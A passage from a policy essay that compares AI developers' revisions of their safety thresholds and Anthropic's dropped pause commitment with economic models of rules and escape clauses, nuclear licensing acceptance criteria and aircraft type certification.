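| Threshold reworded | Google DeepMind sharpens its critical levels | Clearer definitions direct effort to the worst threats | Narrower definitions miss models that the old ones would have caught |
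| Threshold reworded | Meta publishes new rules with a model's safety report | A more advanced model needed broader rules | Meta fitted the rules to results it already had |
| Result reinterpreted | OpenAI still rates GPT-5.6 Sol High after the Hugging Face attack | One attack does not prove the broad ability that Critical requires | A Critical rating would have triggered the promised halt |
| Safeguard requirement narrowed | OpenAI adds an autonomy condition for GPT-5.3-Codex | The authors always intended it and drafted the rule badly | OpenAI could not meet the rule as written |
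| Safeguard adopted early | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Waiting for proof could have exposed the public to attacks | A provisional rating advertises the model's power and leaves OpenAI freer to choose which safeguards apply |

The suspicious explanation is most plausible for the autonomy condition, because OpenAI announced it at launch, an earlier reader had understood the rule differently, and the company lacked the tests it would have needed to comply with the stricter reading. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical less than four weeks after reaffirming Sol's rating. The company was therefore willing to use the label even though this brought delays and closer scrutiny.

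## Time inconsistency, fixed rules and escape clauses

OpenAI announced its autonomy condition when it released a model that might not have met the rule without that condition. A company can easily promise safeguards years ahead, but the promise is harder to keep once a model is ready for release. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in connection with inflation. They call a policy time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best to follow when the time comes to act.

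### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose, with invented figures, that houses on the plain would be worth $10 million to their owners, that a levee would cost $30 million, and that floods would do $50 million of damage without one. The best outcome is an empty plain, so the government announces that it will never build a levee. But if people build houses anyway, the government must choose between spending $30 million and losing $50 million, and it builds the levee. People can predict this, so they ignore the announcement and build. Society ends up $20 million worse off than with an empty plain.

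The government in this example wants what is best for its citizens and makes the best available choice at each point. Kydland and Prescott give this as the reason policymakers should follow rules, "not that they are stupid or evil". If the government could bind itself never to build the levee, nobody would move to the plain, so the levee would be unnecessary.

### Inflation with and without a rule

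Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, applied the idea to central banks. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and unemployment falls. Inflation that everyone expected has no such benefit, because wages already allow for it. Barro and Gordon write the cost to society in each period as

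cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit of a surprise. Take a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in per cent.

The bank chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Each extra point of inflation then adds aπ to the bank's loss and subtracts b. The bank raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a, which is 4 per cent. People know the bank will do this, so they expect 4 per cent and allow for it in their wages. The economy ends up with 4 per cent inflation and no fall in unemployment.

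| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank chooses | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −8 (a gain) |
| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 16 |

A bank that binds itself to zero inflation, and convinces people that it has done so, reduces the loss from 8 to 0. If it only announces zero, people don't believe it, because it could gain another 8 by breaking its word. Belief matters because, as the last row shows, a bank that keeps inflation at zero when everyone expected 4 per cent makes labour more expensive than firms had planned for. The loss is then twice what it would be if the bank had allowed the 4 per cent.

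Barro and Gordon then asked whether concern for its reputation could make the bank keep its word without a law. In their model, people the bank has fooled expect 4 per cent inflation in the next period and then trust it again. Cheating therefore gains the bank 8 now and loses it 8 later. Because the bank gives less weight to later losses, this punishment is too weak to sustain zero inflation, though it can sustain a less ambitious rule. If q is the weight on next period's losses, the lowest inflation rate people will believe is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). This is about 0.2 per cent if the bank discounts the future at 10 per cent a period, and 0.8 per cent if it discounts at 50 per cent.

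### The cost of a rigid rule

Nothing unexpected happens in these examples, which makes the rule look better than it would in practice. A real central bank may face an oil shock or a banking panic that calls for a response the rule forbids. *Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) compares full discretion, a rigid rule, and a rule that the bank can override by accepting a fixed penalty. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented economy where society cares equally about stable prices and full employment. The bank's constant temptation to inflate has size 3, and shocks of every size up to the stated maximum are equally likely.

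| Expected loss (lower is better) | Shocks up to 4 | Shocks up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 20.7 | 28.7 |
| Rigid rule | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Rule that gives way to large shocks | 14.0 | 24.0 |

The rigid rule does better than discretion when shocks are small and worse when they are large. The rule with an override does best in both cases. With the smaller shocks, the best cut-off for overriding the rule is about 3.3, and shocks exceed it 18 per cent of the time. With the larger shocks, the best cut-off is 4, and the bank overrides the rule half the time. If shocks never exceeded 3, the rigid rule would be best.

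The fixed penalty is meant to separate large shocks from small ones, because a central bank will override its rule only when the benefit is greater than the penalty. Nobody has to list the emergencies in advance, which is useful because the worst ones, such as wars and market panics, are rare and hard to foresee. Flood and Isard suggest that the penalty could take the form of smaller bonuses or "endless Congressional testimony". They also warn that announcing a rule is not enough, and that the bank has to follow a precise one in normal times.

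Another remedy, which the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985, is for governments to hand monetary policy to an independent "conservative" central banker who dislikes inflation more than most citizens do. In the first example, a banker who minded inflation four times as much as society would choose inflation of 1 per cent instead of 4, and society's loss would fall from 8 to 0.5. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom later drew on this research when they reformed their central banks, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004).

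However, a conservative banker responds too little to shocks. The economist Susanne Lohmann combined delegation with an escape clause. In her model, the government appoints a conservative banker and can overrule them, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The banker gives way when a shock is extreme, because otherwise the government would step in. British law similarly lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances.

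*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) showed how an escape clause can fail. The penalty for using the clause has to fall on the officials who make the decision, because one they share with everyone else does not correct their incentives. Even a well-chosen penalty can have more than one result. In one of Obstfeld's examples, a government with a fixed exchange rate devalues in about 13 per cent of periods and does better than under a permanently fixed rate. But if workers expect more frequent devaluations, they ask for higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes devaluing more attractive. With the same penalty, the government then devalues in 45 per cent of periods and does worse than under a permanently fixed rate.

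### A developer's promise to delay

Suppose Larch promises to delay any dangerous model whose safeguards are not ready. If people believe the promise, it is worth $30 million to Larch, because cautious engineers join the company and customers trust it. The safeguards have a 40 per cent chance of being late, and a delay would cost $50 million, so the expected cost of keeping the promise is $20 million. Larch therefore expects to gain $10 million by making the promise and keeping it.

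By the time the safeguards are late, the engineers have joined and the customers have signed their contracts. Delaying the launch would cost Larch $50 million, while breaking its promise would do, say, $20 million of damage to its reputation, so it launches. Anyone who foresees this will not believe the promise, so Larch never gets the $30 million.

A penalty above $50 million would make the promise credible, but it would also make Larch more reluctant to promise anything. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the cost of breaking a commitment as a key reason governments avoid strong ones. Larch might also regret a severe penalty if circumstances changed and delay became harmful, for example because a reckless rival was about to take the lead.

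### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in 2023, when it committed to pause training or releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The promise always had an exception for what other developers might do, but the wording changed.

METR had suggested a model clause that year. It would let a developer keep scaling up its models if the developer believed that the risk from others' progress was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy was narrower. According to GovAI, it mentioned loosening the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.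 The second version applied if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic never invoked the clause, but removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. It still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by states, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "no hard commitments". Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies partly on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk others create.

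Anthropic's old policy set strict requirements that the company could relax if a competitor was less careful. According to GovAI, the new policy starts with weaker requirements, and Anthropic adopts stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each company's restraint is useful only if the others join in. The danger from AI depends on every frontier developer, so a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

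Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had helped METR develop the original idea, gave a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. He saw no plausible way to do this without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as severely. He also expected a company that paused alone to look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause could still be right in some future circumstances, but he is not confident that anyone can define them in advance.

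He considered keeping the old policy and invoking its escape clause when necessary, but rejected this partly because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone while the evidence of danger was still inconclusive, and worried that other developers might conclude they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. That concern is reasonable, but other developers could draw the same conclusion if the commitment were removed.

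The collective-action argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Larch and four rivals each create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. If Larch pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from about 5 per cent to 4. If Larch's customers and investors move to the rivals, and each rival's risk rises to 1.3 per cent as a result, the pause raises the total to about 5.2 per cent. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how rivals would respond. The argument is also weaker for a company in the lead, because its rivals' models do not yet pose the danger that its own would. Anthropic partly addresses this by saying it intends to do more when it has a clear lead, but it decides for itself whether its lead is clear.

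### People who had relied on the promise

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how people at Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. thezvi collects other complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation.

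This happened in the Larch example, where the company benefited early on from a promise people believed, then dropped it before it became hard to keep. Most of the evidence for how much people relied on the promise is recollections of private conversations. The most persuasive testimony comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the revision. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Critics most often quoted a past defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, who replied that he had only said the conditions for a pause were clear, and had not promised that they would never change.

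The policy's text allowed changes. Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he always saw the policy as a first draft. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. Cukierman and colleagues describe this reluctance. His account also means that the 2023 promise was so attractive partly because some of the people behind it did not think it was binding.

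Staff knew about the likely change long before outsiders did. According to Thomas, many could read early discussions in January 2025 of a policy similar to the one released more than a year later. Anyone who took a job or supported the company during that year because of the pause commitment lacked information that would have mattered to them.

Some of the harshest critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise in all circumstances. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but also thought it should be held accountable for breaking its word. thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced a decision, but concluded that its remaining "commitments" were statements of intent. In Barro and Gordon's terms, these critics now expect Anthropic to use discretion, and unlike the public in the model, they may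 not start trusting it again after one period.

GovAI also reacted negatively at first, but became more favourable. It thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In its view, a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract less attention. GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without adding transparency. But it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it valued the new reports, especially because they cover models used only inside the company.

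GovAI compared three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. GovAI preferred the last because it was honest about what the company would do. It objected to using the clause because Anthropic would be tempted to argue that its models added only a little risk, even if they added a lot. But GovAI did not consider a better clause, under which someone other than Anthropic would judge how much risk the models added. It suggested that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level.

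### Does the pressure come from the commitment or from self-assessment?

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old policy put pressure on its assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, with little public benefit in his view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

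Karnofsky's account is valuable evidence because he felt this pressure inside a developer, while Barrett and colleagues had to infer it from general psychology. He also had a reason to emphasise it, since it supported the change he wanted. But the pressure doesn't show that the commitment was the mistake. It can distort a verdict only because the company that would lose from a pause also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold.

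Suppose crossing a threshold would cost Larch $50 million. If Larch's own staff interpret an unclear result, that cost gives them a reason to find the model safe. Larch could reduce that pressure by removing the consequence, as Anthropic did, but this would give up the commitment. It could instead keep the commitment and either let an outside evaluator decide or replace the one large consequence with five steps costing $10 million each, so that less depended on any single verdict.

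Karnofsky had reasons not to rely on outsiders yet. Reviewers would see secret information and could damage Anthropic with an unfair verdict that it could not easily rebut in public. Few organisations had the necessary expertise, and some of the most likely candidates had social ties to Anthropic's employees or might receive donations from them. These obstacles were real in February 2026, but METR's reviews later that year showed that an outside body could examine Anthropic's reasoning and publicly disagree with it. Even an outside evaluator would not remove all the pressure, since Larch could still withhold data or put little effort into elicitation.

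Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered a drastic response. The events of November 2026 partly test this prediction. Anthropic's declaration about the automated AI research threshold fits it, because the consequences had become much lighter. But the declaration came just after METR's critical review, so outside scrutiny may have mattered just as much, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

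Even without the pause, Anthropic has other reasons to understate danger. It still writes the report, and a report of high risk can worry customers, investors and regulators. Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Karnofsky's argument about measurement therefore counts mainly against combining a severe consequence with self-assessment. He argues separately that stopping while rivals continue would do little good, and independent evaluation would not resolve that objection. If he is right, Larch should not promise an unconditional pause even if it could measure its models perfectly.

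### Where the comparison with central banks fails

A central bank has no competitor issuing the same currency, so the public benefits when it keeps inflation low. But a developer that delays its own model cannot stop others from releasing theirs, so the delay may not make the public safer.

Central banks also have an agreed measure of success. Official statisticians publish the inflation rate, and anyone can compare it with a 2 per cent target. No such figure exists for the risk from a frontier model, so outsiders can't readily tell whether a developer has kept risk to an acceptable level or has set that level too high.

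A central bank also usually lacks the legal power to change its goals when they become inconvenient, because a legislature sets them. Anthropic's board, however, can amend the company's own policy. Karnofsky objects that revising it took a year of hard work and that "we can revise anytime" is not an accurate description of the process. That effort slows changes down, but it falls mostly on the staff who draft them, and it is not a penalty for weakening a promise.

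Reputation may also restrain a developer less than it restrains a central bank. A central bank sets interest rates repeatedly for decades, so it has many chances to benefit from being trustworthy. A developer may face only a few decisions about a very dangerous model. If its leaders think the next two years will settle who controls the technology, they will give little weight to what people think of them afterwards. In Barro and Gordon's formula, this corresponds to a low q, at which only a modest promise is credible.

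The developer has one advantage over the policymaker in the inflation model, for whom the worst outcome was to keep a promise that nobody believed. If Larch delays a dangerous model, the delay can protect people whether or not they expected it, provided that rivals do not release similar models instead.

### What a good escape clause needs

The economic models and Anthropic's experience suggest four features. The table shows how Larch could write them into its promise to delay.

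| Feature | Purpose | Larch's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trigger | Outsiders can check whether the exception applies | An outside evaluator finds that a rival has offered an equally dangerous model for thirty days without comparable safeguards |
| Public invocation | People can still trust the rule when Larch has not announced an exception | Before release, Larch publishes the finding and states that its own model breaks its normal limit |
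| Cost | Larch uses the exception only when delay would do serious harm | Larch pays $100 million towards independent safety testing, and its senior managers lose a year's bonus |
| Expiry | The exception does not become the new policy | Normal rules return after ninety days unless the evaluator confirms that the trigger still applies |

The second version of Anthropic's clause had a trigger and required some public acknowledgement, but Anthropic itself would have judged whether a rival was "about to pass" a threshold. The clause set no penalty and no end date. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals also lacks both.

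Larch's payment should be large enough to deter it from using the escape clause in ordinary cases and small enough to let it act in an emergency. If a normal delay costs $50 million and a delay that lets a reckless rival take over would cost $300 million, a payment of $100 million would do both. The bonuses matter because managers might otherwise treat the payment as the shareholders' problem. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can list the right circumstances in advance, and the payment partly addresses this because Larch could leave its trigger somewhat broad and rely on the payment to discourage trivial uses, as Flood and Isard's central bank does.

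The clause could still fail to restrain developers. If every developer had one like it, a single careless company could free all the others from their promises. Rivals that expected Larch to use its exception would also have less reason to hold back, and their releases would then trigger it. Obstfeld's second outcome arises in much the same way, when people expect the government to give in and their response makes giving in more attractive. An evaluator should therefore check how many people the rival's model reaches and how much it adds to the danger, instead of letting any unsafe release trigger the exception. The expiry date is also limited, because Larch can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights it has published.

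All of this would be useless if Larch could delete the clause on the morning of a launch. Kydland and Prescott proposed that legislatures adopt simple economic rules, so that any departure is obvious, and that new rules take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Two years is a long time in AI, but Larch could delay any weakening of its policy by six months and let stricter rules apply at once. Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day the company released it. With a six-month delay, the pause commitment would have stayed in force until late August 2026, and anyone who had relied on it would have had time to object or make other plans.

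## Acceptance criteria in nuclear licensing

The owner of an American nuclear plant cannot remove a safety limit just before start-up, because the limit is in federal regulations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must publish any change and invite comments before it takes effect. The NRC's rules set acceptance criteria for calculations of how a reactor would behave in an accident and for checks on a new plant before it receives fuel.

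### The emergency cooling rule

In most reactors, water cools uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and turns the metal into brittle oxide. Brittle tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them, so an emergency system has to pump in water quickly. Owners can't break the main pipe of a working reactor to test the emergency system, so they calculate what would happen.

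The calculation has to cover breaks of many sizes, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe. The limits below come from the government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*.

| Calculated quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) |
| Oxidation at any point | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
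| Hydrogen produced | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and its temperature must stay "acceptably low" afterwards, but neither requirement has a numerical limit.

The limits came out of a long public dispute. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted interim criteria with a temperature limit of 2,300 °F. Critics outside the agency and some of its researchers doubted that the emergency systems would work, and in 1972 and 1973 the agency held more than a hundred days of hearings. It then lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 °F, added the limit on oxidation, and published the final rule in January 1974. Reactor makers took part and knew roughly how their designs would score, but they did not write the rule, and it applied to all of them.

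The 1974 rule also prescribed the calculation method, in an annex called Appendix K. Analysts had to make pessimistic assumptions, such as that decay would produce 20 per cent more heat than the standard estimate. This left an owner little room to choose a convenient method, but the calculated result was probably too high by an unknown amount.

In 1988 the NRC began allowing owners to use realistic calculations instead of those prescribed in Appendix K. Owners who do so must compare their method with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. NRC guidance treats 95 per cent as high enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the calculated temperature is 2,150 °F under Appendix K. A realistic calculation gives 1,600 °F with a standard error of 150 °F, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1,850 °F. The limit is still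 2,200 °F, but the owner now has a margin of 350 degrees instead of 50, and might use it to run the reactor at higher power.

The updated grading rubric in the Claude Opus 4 trial had a similar effect, because it lowered an earlier model's score while the limits stayed the same. But the NRC made its change in a published rule that covered every owner and kept the old method available.

The regulation also requires an owner to report any error in the calculation that affects the temperature, at least once a year and within 30 days if the effect exceeds 50 °F. The sizes of the errors are added together, whatever their direction. If one correction raises the temperature by 30 degrees and another lowers it by 30, the total is 60 and the owner must report within 30 days. Under a rule like this, Larch would have had to disclose that it had excluded seven successful hacking runs, even if it had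 later found seven failures to correct in the other direction.

### Research that overtook the limits

Plant owners began to leave fuel in their reactors for longer, which engineers call higher burnup. Researchers found that cladding absorbs hydrogen during long service and can then become brittle well before 17 per cent of it has oxidised. In March 2014 the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits that accounted for such mechanisms. In *Draft Final Rule*, the agency's top manager, McCree (2016), asked the commissioners to approve a final version.

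In July 2026 the regulation still contained the limits of 2,200 °F and 17 per cent, and it had last been amended in 2007. The delay does not show that any reactor was unsafe, because many plants may be so far below the old limits that they would also meet the new ones. But a plant could pass the official test with cladding that is too brittle according to the newer research.

Outsiders can petition for a change, but this has been slow as well. Mark Leyse argued in two petitions that experiments on bundles of fuel rods undercut parts of the rule. The NRC combined the petitions in October 2010 and published its refusal in January 2021 (NRC, 2021). In August 2022 it received the opposite request from Ralph Meyer, who asked it to abolish the temperature and oxidation limits.

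Anthropic replaced its sample autonomy tasks within about a year without first updating its policy. The NRC's procedure prevents that kind of substitution, but it also kept in force a limit that the agency's staff wanted to replace.

### The checks at Vogtle Unit 3

Under the older American system, a company got a permit to build a plant and applied separately for a licence to operate it, so it could spend billions before learning whether it could start the reactor. In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, Part 52 of its regulations, under which a company can get one combined licence before construction. The licence lists the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC, that the finished plant must satisfy.

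Each entry sets out a design commitment, a way to check it and the result that counts as a pass. In an invented example, the commitment is that a pump can deliver enough emergency water, the check is a test with the pump running, and the passing result is a measured flow of at least 100 litres a second. World Nuclear News' *Georgia Power takes next step for Vogtle 4* explains that most entries come from the standard reactor design and the rest from the site.

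Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process. Its operator, Southern Nuclear, received the licence in February 2012 and eventually had 398 entries to close. It notified the NRC as it completed each one, and NRC staff reviewed the notices and inspected the related work. On 3 August 2022 the NRC (2022) found that the plant met all the criteria and authorised Southern Nuclear to load fuel.

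The arrangement also restrains the regulator. Once the NRC has certified a standard design, it does not review that design again for each plant, and it can impose changes only on listed grounds. Southern Nuclear could therefore invest knowing that the NRC would not add a new test at the end. A journal gives authors similar protection when it accepts a Registered Report before seeing the results.

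These checks show only that the builder followed the approved design. The NRC had already made the harder judgement, that the design was safe, when it certified the design. An AI developer has no comparable blueprint for a trained model, so an equivalent list could show that Larch had installed its filters and security controls, but could not rule out an unexpected ability in the model.

### Changing the criteria during construction

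Builders inevitably find errors in the plans. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, reports that construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 required nearly 200 licence amendments, more than one a month.

Some of these concerned the ITAAC themselves. For example, Southern Nuclear asked to merge several entries so that it could complete and close them more efficiently. To change an entry, it needed both a licence amendment and an exemption from the certified design. The NRC had to consider whether the reasons for an exemption outweighed any loss of safety from making the plant less standard. It never refused a request on that ground alone. This may mean that the test was pointless, or that it discouraged Southern Nuclear from making weak requests.

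Other amendments were clearly a waste of effort. The standard design put some information in a category that nobody could change without permission. In one document this included the bibliography, so Southern Nuclear needed a licence amendment to edit it. In 2018 the NRC let the company make many such changes without approval, provided they met certain conditions. In 2024 the company asked to remove the restricted categories from its licence entirely. The NRC replied that this raised policy questions better suited to a general rule, and the company withdrew the request.

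The July 2026 proposal would let owners depart from many design descriptions without permission if the change had little effect on safety. Changing the ITAAC would still require a licence amendment, but no longer an exemption as well. Larch could divide its evaluation plan in the same way. Its engineers could fix a typo or replace a broken server on their own authority, but would need outside approval to change the number of attempts, the scoring or the pass mark.

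### British limits and objectives

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses pairs of numbers with a wide gap between them. The table gives examples from ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

| Accident risk from a site or facility | Upper level, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given individual from radiation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
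| A dose of over 1,000 millisieverts to someone off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR regards a risk above the upper level as unacceptable. Below the lower level, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and do not seek further improvements. Between the two levels, the owner must by law reduce the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". Anthropic also set two cut-offs for virology exercises, but it left models in the middle range to further evaluation, whereas a British owner in the middle range has to keep looking for improvements. Deciding what is reasonably practicable still takes judgement, as does applying OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

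The upper level also allows exceptions. An older plant can exceed it and keep running if the owner shows that no reasonable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. ONR warns inspectors to be wary of owners who justify a period of higher risk by its short duration and then repeatedly extend it. The expiry date in Larch's escape clause would need the same scrutiny.

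Regulators have changed what the two numbers mean, which comparing the figures in successive editions would not show. The upper number was once called a "basic safety limit". *The new safety assessment principles*, by the consultancy Risktec, describes how inspectors renamed it a "level" and turned the criteria into targets in an earlier revision. The lower number has been called a "basic safety objective". EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* cites official guidance that meeting this objective could help a new reactor's designers show that they had reduced risk far enough. In the 2026 draft, regulators rename it a "regulatory focus level" and tell inspectors not to treat it as a target.

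Nobody can check such small risks against experience. If ten sites each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed 100 people, the chance of one or more such accidents in fifty years would be about 0.5 per cent. Engineers instead estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail and combine those rates in a model of the plant. Larch did something similar with its ten groups of attackers, but engineers have records of pump failures to base their estimates on.

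### What makes the criteria workable

The American temperature limit is useful because it is closely tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. A laboratory can heat a piece of cladding in steam, cool it with water and see whether it breaks, and the same alloy will behave in much the same way inside a reactor. Nobody has yet established such a direct link between a model's score on hacking tasks and the damage the model would do.

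When regulators set the limit in 1974, they did not anticipate how hydrogen would affect fuel after long use. Researchers later discovered the problem because they kept testing the material for decades after the limit took effect. A fixed criterion therefore needs continuing research and someone with the authority to act on the findings.

The NRC has that authority, and it can restrict a reactor's operation if an owner's calculations do not follow the rule. Owners keep some discretion because they still run the calculations, but they can't respond to a bad result by moving the limit, as xAI could when it removed its limit on dishonesty.

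### New reactor rules in 2026

Old criteria fit new technology poorly. A temperature limit for zirconium tubes is of little use for a reactor without them, and companies with unusual designs have had to seek exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants. The NRC finished an alternative framework, Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as optional, based more on risk and performance, and able to accommodate a wider range of technologies.

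The July proposal would go further by letting companies under the older rules propose their own acceptance criteria without seeking an exemption. The NRC reasons that many fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose reflect what engineers knew when they wrote them, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Companies would propose their own criteria, as AI developers do now, but the NRC would have to approve them and would keep a record of approved alternatives for later applicants to use.

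Another part of the proposal would let owners make some changes to their analysis methods without approval, provided they followed an approved programme for validating models. This could bring better methods into use sooner. It would also give owners more discretion over the choice of method, which can matter as much as the limit, as the 1988 change to the cooling rule showed.

On the same day, however, the NRC proposed to rely more on explicit numerical limits for radiation doses and to drop the principle that doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable", which is similar to the British duty. NRC officials said the principle had led to open-ended, subjective expectations at very low doses.

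A further package followed in September, and its aims included a new way of deciding when existing plants must meet new requirements (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In October the NRC finalised a narrower rule that lets applicants use test data from government reactor programmes. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under a May 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing.

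The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the commissioners would review a final version of the main package around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That would be less than two years after the order, whereas the revised cladding limits had been with the commissioners for ten years when the package appeared. Both changes had to go through public rulemaking, so the difference in speed is probably due more to political priority than to procedure.

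## Acceptance criteria in aircraft type certification

Aircraft makers, like reactor builders, spend years on a design while the safety rules keep changing. Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate confirming that the design meets the rules. Near the start of the project, the FAA decides which rules apply, and it agrees with the company on how to test the design against them.

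### The order of work

A design's certification basis is the set of rules it must meet. Under eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, these are normally the rules in force on the day the company applies. The company may choose to follow a later amendment, but it must then also follow any other amendment the FAA considers directly related.

An application for an airliner's type certificate is valid for five years, and one for most other aircraft is valid for three, unless the FAA agreed to a longer period at the outset. If the certificate is not issued in that time, the company can file a new application under current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it must meet the rules in force on a date that precedes the certificate by no more than the original time limit. For example, a company that applied to certify an airliner in January 2020 and received the certificate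 in January 2028 would have to meet the rules in force in January 2023 or later.

The company next proposes its means of compliance, the tests and analyses that will show the design meets each rule. It sets these out in a certification plan, and the FAA must approve the plan and every revision.

If an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, with the applicant's participation. These must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. A company can also ask for an "equivalent level of safety" finding, which is meant to let it meet a rule in a different way without lowering the standard. In 2003, for example, the FAA let companies use such findings to follow an expert committee's proposed revision of the system safety rules before the agency had adopted it.

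### One failure in a billion hours

The system safety rules allow a failure to be more likely if its effects are milder. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) gives the probability limits for the two most severe classes of failure.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | Less than 1 in 1 billion |
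| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Reduced control or more work for the crew | "Remote" |

As with reactor accidents, engineers have to calculate the first figure from the failure rates of parts. Demonstrating it in flight with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours.

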